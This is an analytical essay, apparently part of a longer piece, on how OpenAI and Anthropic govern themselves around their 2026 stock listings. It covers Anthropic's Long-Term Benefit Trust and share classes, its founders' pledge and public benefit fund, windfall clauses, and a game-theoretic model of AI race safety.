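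A stock market listing would put more pressure on the structure. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would be ill-advised at that moment because of what safety would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI may have put safety before money, but it was also under investigation for the Hugging Face attack, and an ordinary company in that position might well have waited too.

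OpenAI reportedly still plans to list in 2027 or sooner. It has not confirmed that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's power over models would stay the same after a listing. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may use its power too timidly. Fried, by contrast, fears that future directors will use it as boldly as those at Ben & Jerry's did, and investors who share his fear will pay less for the shares. If the structure keeps OpenAI from listing at a reasonable price, he told Gioino, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Bonta would then have to decide whether to loosen the terms for a company he is suing for endangering the public.

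## Anthropic's benefit trust and its stock market listing

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, which it oversees, so a delay that lowers the company's value leaves the Foundation with less to give away. Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by letting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own none of its shares, choose most of its directors.

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the child for whom the trustee in *Keech v Sandford* held a lease. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means its trustees pursue a stated aim instead of looking after particular people. Delaware law permits such trusts. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October, the trust's aim is to help ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation.

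When a trust has no beneficiaries, someone else has to enforce the trustees' duties. According to an early account of the trust agreement, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company can do this, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. A trust meant to benefit humanity therefore relies on the company it oversees and that company's larger investors to enforce it.

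### How the trustees' power works

The trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. At first they could elect one of five, and the number was due to rise to two and then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), depending on dates and on how much money the company had raised (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees have had the right to elect four of its members since February 2026, although filling one of those four seats requires an additional approval.

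The right to elect a majority of the board helps only if the trustees use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that one of their four seats was still empty in early October, after Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken a tie between the two groups unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trustees' appointees therefore could not outvote the other directors, though the trustees could have changed this by filling the vacancy.

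Four of the trust's five seats are filled, and Lichtenberg (2026) lists the trustees in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them made their name in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker may still be very good at asking executives awkward questions, which is much of a trustee's job, but the trustees need someone to tell them which questions to ask about a new model.

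Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can stay as long as their colleagues reappoint them. The founders therefore don't choose new trustees, but they helped choose the original ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both are possible because people usually choose successors who resemble them. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five individuals.

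The trustees influence Anthropic by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes them as able to block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trustees block decisions mostly through the directors they elect.

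Rights to advance notice make this more practical. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If managers wanted to hand such a model to another company, the trustees would hear about it first and could ask their directors to vote against it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. This could work for a large deal that takes weeks to arrange, but it would be much harder for a product launch that managers settle in a few days. Frazier also said he had seen no explicit rule that gives the board the final say over releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer powers here, because it can order the company to halt a release.

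### Who can overrule the trustees

Early critics of the trust worried more about who could stop the trustees than about what the trustees could do. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the full terms. Under an earlier charter, described in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, any change to the charter's rules on the trust needed the support of a set proportion of shareholders and at least 75% of the board. Once the trustees had chosen most of the directors, this requirement would have protected the trustees well against changes to the charter, but not necessarily to the separate trust agreement.

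In October 2026, loops found nothing in the updated charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one would have required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret, and asked Anthropic to publish it.

The listing changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. Anthropic created another special class of shares, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. These shares also carry no claim on profits, and their holders vote only on limited matters.

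Requiring the employees' agreement is better than letting the founders act alone. Many people joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might refuse to help abolish a trust that had stopped a dangerous release. But employees also own ordinary shares. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated even though they had no vote. If Anthropic's trustees used their directors to dismiss Amodei and most of the staff sided with him, the founders and employees might be able to legally abolish the trust. The trustees have to consider that possibility before they act.

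### What the public bought

Anthropic sold 956 million new shares to the public at $83 each in November, and existing holders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). The public offering was worth about $81 billion. Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private sale, and the banks that managed the offering used an option to buy more. Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to the holders who sold. Trading began on 19 November.

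The company now has five classes of shares, which divide money and votes in different ways.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together worth 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
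| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Election of four of the seven directors |

The general vote decides most questions that go to shareholders, including who fills the three board seats outside the trust's control. The founders' Class F share always gives them 50.1% of that vote, enough to win it, however many Class A shares the company issues. They also own Class A shares, so their total is somewhat higher. Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a "controlled company", so it can skip some of the usual requirements for independent directors.

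The founders decide by majority how to cast their share of the vote. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can therefore control it. Two of the seven are siblings. If no majority agrees, their share is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders' share ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. These limits make Class F slightly more like an office than an ordinary controlling block of shares is, because it depends on founders remaining in the group. But the founders can still vote for any reason they like.

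Anthropic warned buyers that they generally could not change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". It also stated on the front page of the prospectus that its directors have a duty to balance profit with other interests. An investor who later complains that a safety delay reduced the share price will find it hard to claim that they were not warned.

The prospectus also gives investors reason to expect Anthropic to move fast. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal company. On his reading, its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also understood Anthropic to be ruling out most slowdowns unless the whole industry joined in. So investors have agreed in advance to some sacrifice of profit, but they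 have also put money into a company that is competing to build better AI quickly.

### Who is separated from the money

The trustees are the clearest case of power separated from profit. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it stated that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors (Anthropic, 2026). They would not lose money by pressing for a delay that cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, or make money by allowing a release that added as much.

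Trustees who own no shares can still enjoy the influence and esteem of the position, and a trustee who caused a public crisis might lose both. Shah and Fontaine run nonprofits that need outside funding, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes. The promise creates possible conflicts of interest that a ban on owning shares cannot prevent, though it does not suggest that either man would soften his judgment for a grant. As a simple precaution, trustees' organisations could refuse money from the founders.

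The separation is weaker among the directors, who are closer to the company's decisions. The rule against owning shares covers the trustees who choose a majority of the directors, but not the directors themselves. Listed companies usually pay directors partly in shares, so a trustee with no financial stake can elect a director who stands to gain.

The seven founders have a large financial stake in the company, since each owns about 240 million Class A shares. In the table, their control looks as detached from wealth as the trustees' control does because their Class F share has no claim on profits. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, a safety decision that lowered the share price by 1% would have cost each founder about $213 million. If each had already given away 80% of those shares, as they have promised to do, the loss would have been about $43 million, which is still enough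 to matter to most people.

Separate share classes let shareholders own much less without losing control. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. That would put them in a position like Altman's at OpenAI, with great power and little direct financial interest. Donors can sometimes also keep the votes attached to the shares they give away. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

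Anthropic's business partners, by contrast, have money at stake but no general vote. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before counting the shares that the banks bought under their option. Neither can elect a director who promises faster growth, but their contracts give them other kinds of influence. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner cautions that a supplier's contractual rights do not show that it has ever used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a company with bills this large needs its revenue to keep growing, whoever controls the votes. The $117 billion from the offering eases that need somewhat, since it would cover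 more than a year and a half of payments at the current rate.

### Founder control as a shield

The case for letting the founders keep control after the listing can be put like this:

1. Most shareholders want the share price to rise.
2. Some decisions that make AI safer will lower the share price.
3. Directors whom shareholders can remove will avoid making such decisions.
4. So AI will be safer if shareholders cannot remove the directors.

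The argument is good, though limited. A public benefit corporation's directors may lawfully put safety before profit, but a hostile majority of shareholders could replace them with directors who won't. At Anthropic that cannot happen while the founders and the trustees keep their special shares. A rival can't take over the company by offering shareholders a high price, and an investment fund can't win a board seat by campaigning for faster releases.

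Evidence from other companies suggests that founder control need not hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founder control helps companies plan, or because only the most attractive companies can persuade investors to accept it. Either way, Ritter measured returns to shareholders, which can be high even when a company puts other people at risk.

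The conclusion also doesn't justify everything the founders received. It justifies keeping control away from people who want the share price to rise, and each founder has billions of dollars that depend on it. Anthropic could have protected itself from outside shareholders equally well by giving the 50.1% to the trust. Its reason for not doing so, in the prospectus Wise quotes, is that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is the same kind of claim as the premise that the people who now control frontier AI are careful, and it is again made by the people who benefit from it.

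Handing the founders' votes to the trust would move power from seven people to five, which would not obviously make anyone else more equal to those who hold it. Kolodny's preference for less unequal arrangements therefore does not settle the matter, and the comparison has to depend on which group would serve the public better. The founders know far more about AI than the trustees do and have spent years thinking about its risks, but the trustees have much less to lose from caution. A founder could reasonably add that dividing power between the two groups is safer than giving all of it to either, since each can resist some of the other's mistakes.

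This division of power answers one common objection to founder control, that the founder can't be removed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the whole board, so directors who tried to dismiss him would risk being removed first. At Anthropic, the trustees choose four of the seven directors, and a board majority can normally replace a chief executive, so Amodei's job is less secure than Zuckerberg's, at least on paper.

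The case against founder control is strongest over a long period. People change, so the founders' careful intentions in 2021 are weak evidence of how they will behave in 2040. Neither the public nor the investors who paid nearly $120 billion for shares can vote them out. If competition gradually persuades the founders that caution is pointless, the arrangement that protects them from impatient shareholders will also protect them from shareholders who want more caution. This is unlikely to matter often, but it could. Pension funds that invest across the whole economy would lose a great deal if an AI catastrophe damaged it, and they might prefer that Anthropic move more slowly even if it made less money.

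### What happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI

The Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, know of only three companies that have let guardians of a mission override investors: those two and Anthropic. They use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that such guardians will harm both investors and the mission.

The directors who guarded Ben & Jerry's mission chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and Unilever could not easily remove them. Fried told Gioino that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it harmed Unilever. After the dispute over sales in Israel, Unilever separated from its entire ice cream business, so the directors could never again harm it in this way.

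Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because somebody can stop its guardians, the trustees. When Gioino interviewed him in June, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried expected the trustees to steer the company but to back off if investors strongly disliked their plans. He also noted that the trustees choose only a majority of the board and that some decisions need more than a simple majority of directors. He thinks OpenAI's guardians are hardly more constrained today than when they dismissed Altman.

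A trustee who backs off when investors object strongly enough is reassuring to them but should worry anyone who relies on the trustees for protection. Such a trustee will be useful in small disagreements but much less useful in the largest ones, when the most money is at stake. Since the listing, ordinary investors have had much less chance of using the power Fried described. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees now mainly have to fear an alliance of founders and employees, the people whose decisions they are supposed to check.

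Fried is probably right that guardians who can never lose will eventually do something foolish. But for about two decades after Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, disagreements stayed private, and the guardians may have won some of them without outsiders knowing. They lost when they took a very public stand on an issue that much of the world was already fighting about. OpenAI's directors also lost a public fight. Anthropic's trustees could learn from both cases by settling most disputes privately.

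Outsiders can't distinguish private influence from no influence. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. This gives the trustees a regular chance to tell the public when they disagreed with the managers and what happened next.

Fried also warns that needing the trust's agreement can throw "sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Some friction is part of the trust's purpose, because Anthropic believes its products could cause a catastrophe, though an investor might see it as a drawback.

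### Mythos and the training delay

Nobody has yet seen the trustees defeat the founders on an important question. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. The trustees reportedly had a part in this decision. Their part was valuable if they persuaded managers who had wanted a wider release, but less so if they merely approved what Amodei had already decided. A record of what the managers proposed before they consulted the trustees would show which happened.

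The founders' later actions are better evidence about them. On 30 November, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects would continue.

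Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about a twentieth of its length. A large gap is to be expected, because other developers are still training their models and Anthropic is still running smaller experiments. But the estimate measures only how much later the danger arrives. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and if it uses the time well, its next model could be safer even if dangerous capabilities elsewhere are almost as advanced by then as they would have been without the delay.

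The delay is also evidence for the shield argument. The founders acted without the rest of the industry, which Mowshowitz had not expected when he read their prospectus a month earlier, and shareholders could not vote to punish them for it. But Amodei announced the delay as the company's decision, so outsiders can learn little from it about whether the trustees could have imposed a delay that he opposed.

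### What a costly act shows about motives

A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a promise, which anybody can make, but people often treat it as proof. It distinguishes sincere people from insincere ones only if the insincere would have been less likely to make it.

Suppose an outsider thinks Anthropic's founders are equally likely to put safety first or to want mainly to look as if they do. Founders who put safety first would delay training with a probability of 0.8. If a delay does little harm to the business and brings good publicity, founders who care mainly about appearances might delay with a probability of 0.4. Seeing the delay should then raise the outsider's confidence that the founders put safety first from 50% to 0.8/1.2, or about 67%. If the delay harms the business so much that founders who care mainly about appearances would delay with a probability of only 0.1, confidence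 should rise to 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

So the cost of the delay matters. Six weeks is a long time in AI, and Anthropic may lose customers next year to rivals with newer models. But investors did not seem alarmed. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November and were about $120 on 4 December, which added roughly $7.5 billion to each founder's holding. Other news moved the price too, including OpenAI's disappointing sales, and the shares might have risen further without the delay. Even so, the founders may have acted entirely for safety, but like the chief executive whose shares went up when she postponed a dangerous model, they have not yet had to choose between safety and the value of their shares.

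They had other possible reasons. The statement calling Anthropic unsafe had appeared less than two weeks earlier, so a visible act of caution could help repair the company's reputation. The timing was also convenient, because Anthropic already had the $117 billion, and announcing a delay during the sale might have lowered the price of the new shares. None of this shows that Amodei was insincere. Someone who sincerely wanted to make AI safer would also prefer to raise the money first, because the company would then have more to spend on safety.

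Mowshowitz has said that a long, costly pause would prove him wrong. A six-week delay during which the share price rises by about a third probably doesn't meet that test, though it is more than he expected from reading the prospectus.

Another part of the same announcement may be a harder test. Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no fixed end, and each week gives competitors a chance to take customers. If a rival releases a much better model and Anthropic's shares fall, the founders will be accepting a visible financial loss if they keep the pause in place.

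## Windfall clauses and pledges to give the money away

Voting rights determine who controls a developer, but not who should get the money if it becomes enormously profitable. A company could decide that in advance by promising to share such profits while they are still hypothetical and the promise costs little.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever reach an unprecedented size. They suggested a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They wanted the donations to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and to stop a few companies' shareholders from receiving most of the benefit. They thought such a windfall was unlikely but not implausible.

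### The payment schedule

Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit.

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level, and a company makes a pre-tax profit of 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the last $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is $250.8 billion, or about 10% of its profit.

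That would be a huge donation, but the company would still have about $2.15 trillion before tax. Even a company that earned 10% of world output would give away only about 18% of its profit. At these rates, shareholders would keep most of any surplus gain under a windfall clause.

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had made a profit equal to 1% of world output. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco made more than 0.1%. Anthropic would owe nothing under the windfall clause today even if all its revenue were profit, since its third-quarter sales equal only $68 billion at an annual rate.

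The 1% rate brings in little money, but it has a legal purpose, because a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The gradual brackets mean that a company always keeps more by earning more, so it has no special reason to stay just below a threshold. It might still try to move profits into a subsidiary, so O’Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group.

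### Directors, investors and enforcement

The directors of an ordinary American company have to act in its best interests. O'Keefe and colleagues think they can still legally promise away its profits, because the company will probably never have to pay and can gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments immediately. In the example above, a 1% chance of owing $250.8 billion costs about $2.5 billion on average. A 20% chance costs about $50 billion, which directors would find much harder to defend.

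This argument may still hold. A company with annual profits equal to 1% of world output, valued at 20 times those profits, would be worth $24 trillion, about 15 times as much as Anthropic in early December. Investors therefore seem to think such profits are still unlikely or a long way off.

Investors might still prefer a company that has not signed. If careful developers were the most willing to sign, they would then have more trouble raising money than careless ones. A clause could avoid this by covering only the shares that exist when the company signs, but the company could then escape most of its obligation by selling new shares. If it had 100 shares at signing and later sold 300 more, a 50% donation rate would take only 12.5% of its total profit.

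A windfall clause would be a contract between the company and the organisation that distributes the money. This makes it stronger than a public pledge, because the organisation could sue if the company refused to pay. But the clause offers less protection if the company can choose who runs the organisation, because the two could agree to change the contract.

No major developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI probably came closest. It helped fund the research by O'Keefe and colleagues, who discuss its profit cap as a variant of their idea. But OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025.

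### A model of the race

A windfall clause might also make AI safer by reducing the prize for winning. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this idea by adding a clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, each company has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other company gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

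Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its nearest rival's, everyone knows this, and *e* is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing a safety level just over 0.2 lower. Overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the rival, and staying behind is worth 0.2*s*. The two are equal when *s* is 0.25. If the leader were any safer, the rival would overtake it, so the leader chooses 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

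Under a windfall clause, the winner donates part of the prize. If companies would much rather see money go to good causes than to a rival, losing becomes less painful and they have less reason to cut corners on safety. The table assumes a company thinks donating the whole prize would be only 20% as bad as a disaster.

| Share of the prize the winner donates | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
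|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Even a winner that gives away 80% of the prize is better off, because it is now certain to have a prize. Bova and colleagues found that companies often benefit from joining a windfall clause, especially when the race is most dangerous. In theory, a clause can guarantee full safety and leave every company better off on average if they sign before anyone has a clear lead. Companies also rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead.

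However, the effect on safety depends heavily on the share of profit donated. Under the schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that earned 2% of world output would donate about 10% of its profit, which barely improves safety in this example. They designed the schedule mainly to share wealth. A clause meant to slow a race might have to take most of the prize, and investors would resist that much more strongly.

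Companies might also refuse to join because they would benefit from their rivals' caution without signing. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. No company would then lose by signing first, but a single refusal would keep the clause from taking effect. That condition is hard to meet with at least nine major developers in several countries.

Companies also have to believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They reply that companies have a strong incentive to find a way to make a credible clause because they would gain a lot from one. That incentive exists before the race, but afterwards the winner has the money and no longer needs its rivals to be careful.

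### Who chooses where the money goes

The model treats each company as a single person who would rather keep money than donate it. But a chief executive may enjoy the influence and admiration that come from giving away a fortune. Critics argue that a windfall clause could make the race worse if it leaves her in charge of the donations.

In an ordinary company, most of the profit belongs to shareholders, and the chief executive can't spend it on her own projects. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that earns $2.4 trillion. Without a windfall clause, her share of the profit is $240 billion. With a clause that lets her choose the recipients, she directs $251 billion in donations and still has a $215 billion share of the rest. She can't spend the donations on herself, but very rich people often care more about politics, science or their place in history than about buying more luxuries. A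 promise to benefit humanity would rule out few of the things she might want to fund.

A windfall clause also gives the signer's rivals more to fear from losing. A losing chief executive who owns shares in the winning company, perhaps through an index fund, gets some benefit from its profits. A clause would reduce that benefit and give the winner a vast budget for causes the loser may hate.

In the race model, a clause makes no difference if the winner values money she donates as much as money she keeps, and the losers dislike both equally. The chance of avoiding disaster then stays at 25%. If controlling the donations raises the value of winning from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the value of losing to a safe rival from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance falls to about 21%. These figures are invented, but they show that a clause helps only if the winner really gives something up.

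Defenders of the clause can reply that O'Keefe and colleagues never meant the chief executive to choose where the money goes. They describe separate organisations that would distribute it, and suggest that these publish reasons for important decisions and require at least two people to approve each payment. This answers the objection if the organisations are independent. But O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies to support the arrangement, and a company might support it only if people friendly to the company are in charge.

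Supervision by the company's board is less convincing because founders often have great influence over who sits on it. Another suggestion is to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their shares. This would prevent one person from controlling the money, but a shareholder who already gives to charity could give less of her own money, so the clause would cost her little.

The best answer is for all the companies to name the same recipients in advance. Winning would then not give any chief executive money to spend as they chose, and the losers would know that the same recipients would get the money whoever won. Good recipients are hard to choose decades ahead, but the companies could agree on a rule instead of a list. The simplest rule would be to pay everyone alive the same amount. In the example, each person would get about $30, and nobody would gain power by deciding how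 to spend $250 billion.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation already owns a large part of the company it controls, so it doesn't have to wait for a windfall. Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

It has spent very little of this. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In October 2025 the Foundation promised $25 billion, without saying when it would give the money. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year for health research and for helping people cope with AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health.

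Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake, while the law would require a private foundation to spend 5%, which on $200 billion would be $10 billion a year. The critics find the slow pace odd because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The Foundation has some excuse, since it made its first full-time hires only in March and a new organisation that rushed to spend $10 billion would probably waste a lot of it. It has also recruited good people, including Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research.

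The stake gives a public purpose a share of OpenAI's gains that would otherwise go to investors and employees, but it doesn't limit what shareholders such as Brockman can earn. Because the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, people who oversee OpenAI's business also control an enormous charitable budget. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the Foundation's work on helping society withstand the dangers of AI. He knows the subject well, but researchers who want his grants may hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

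Not For Private Gain also warns that the Foundation may pay for things the company should buy itself. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute directly from their businesses. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid from its own revenue, the grant saved its shareholders money and gave workers nothing extra.

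The Foundation also loses money whenever a safety delay lowers OpenAI's value. A 0.5% fall would cost it as much as it has pledged to give away in a year.

The Foundation could reduce this conflict by gradually selling most of its shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would still have the power to appoint directors. It would give up some of any gains if OpenAI became far more valuable, and large sales would be difficult before a stock market listing, but it would have less money at stake when it had to stop a release.

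### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Fortune (2026) reports that the Anthropic co-founders made a non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports the figure as 80% of their shares in the company, which is probably a similar amount. As reported, the pledge has no deadline and names no recipients.

At the early December share price, each founder would give away about $23 billion and keep nearly $6 billion. That would be extremely generous, but each would still have far more than most people would need as an incentive to do work they believed in.

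Until the founders donate their shares, they keep the gain they have pledged to give up. They can still vote the shares, borrow against them or change their minds. Each founder raised roughly $280 million by selling shares in the offering, and whether each donates 80% of that, about $224 million, will be an early test of the pledge. Public opinion may help enforce it, because a founder who broke such a famous promise would lose a great deal of esteem.

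A founder bound by a pledge would still care about the share price. Suppose she plans to spend her pledged $23 billion on preventing malaria. If a delay cuts the share price by 10%, she loses about $600 million of the money she meant to keep, and her malaria programme loses $2.3 billion. If she cares about malaria as much as she says, the programme's loss may trouble her more than her own. She may therefore want a higher share price at least as much as she did before the pledge, though for less selfish reasons.

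Her reason is also impersonal only if it doesn't require her to be the donor. If she would be equally content for an independent charity to receive the shares now and fund the same work, she wants malaria prevented. If she would object, part of what she wants is to decide how the money is spent. She could have good grounds for objecting, such as doubts about the charity's competence, but she would then be claiming special judgment about spending the money as well as about building AI.

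The founders could address most of these concerns by giving the shares irrevocably to independent organisations that sell them on a fixed schedule. They would still control Anthropic, but they would lose the pleasure and influence of choosing the recipients later, so this would be good evidence that they don't want the money for power or prestige.

### Anthropic's public benefit fund

On 18 October, about a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a plan that resembles a windfall clause. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay people such as workers who suffer because of AI.

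ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about 20% of the company would go to the public good with the founders' pledge and a scheme in which Anthropic matches shares that its employees donate. The founders' pledge makes up about half of that. The fund's first 5% would be worth roughly $78 billion at the early December price.

How much the fund would receive depends on what "every 50% increase" means. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic's value reaches $10 trillion. If each step adds half of the baseline, or $500 billion, there are 18 steps and the fund could hold 41% of the company. If each step is a value 50% higher than the previous one, there are only five and the fund could hold 15%. When EconoTimes described the plan on 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline. It promised to publish more about the milestones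 and how it would govern the fund.

One advantage of linking the fund to the company's value, as O'Keefe and colleagues noticed, is that managers can't easily understate a share price without upsetting shareholders. But a windfall clause would oblige the company to pay, whereas Anthropic's board may decide not to add any shares after the first 5%.

Anthropic also keeps control of the money. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this structure because it allows more kinds of giving than a charity could do, but such companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Anthropic had not said by 21 October who would oversee the fund, but an owner normally controls a company it wholly owns, so Anthropic's board would have the final say unless it gave that power away. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose most of the board is some protection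 against the founders using the fund for their own projects. Anthropic also rules out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political donations, although a company can win plenty of political goodwill by giving money to people who have lost their jobs.

The fund would take value from all shareholders, including the founders, so it would slightly reduce the founders' gain. It could also complicate the separation of power from profit that the trust was meant to achieve. If the directors elected by the trustees also control the fund, they will have billions of dollars for good causes at stake whenever they consider a delay.

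The milestones could strengthen this temptation. With a baseline of $1 trillion, a rise from $1.49 trillion to $1.5 trillion would let the board add shares worth $30 billion to the fund. A director who wanted to help unemployed workers would have a reason to want that last increase quickly. Anthropic could avoid the problem by adding shares in small, automatic steps and having the fund run by people who have no say over Anthropic's models.

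### Giving the public a share directly

If governments received the money instead of foundations, elected representatives could decide how to spend it. EconoTimes reports that in April OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in a wide range of AI companies and other businesses and could pay the returns to citizens. Such a fund would lose much less than the OpenAI Foundation if one developer delayed a model. OpenAI left open how to finance the fund.

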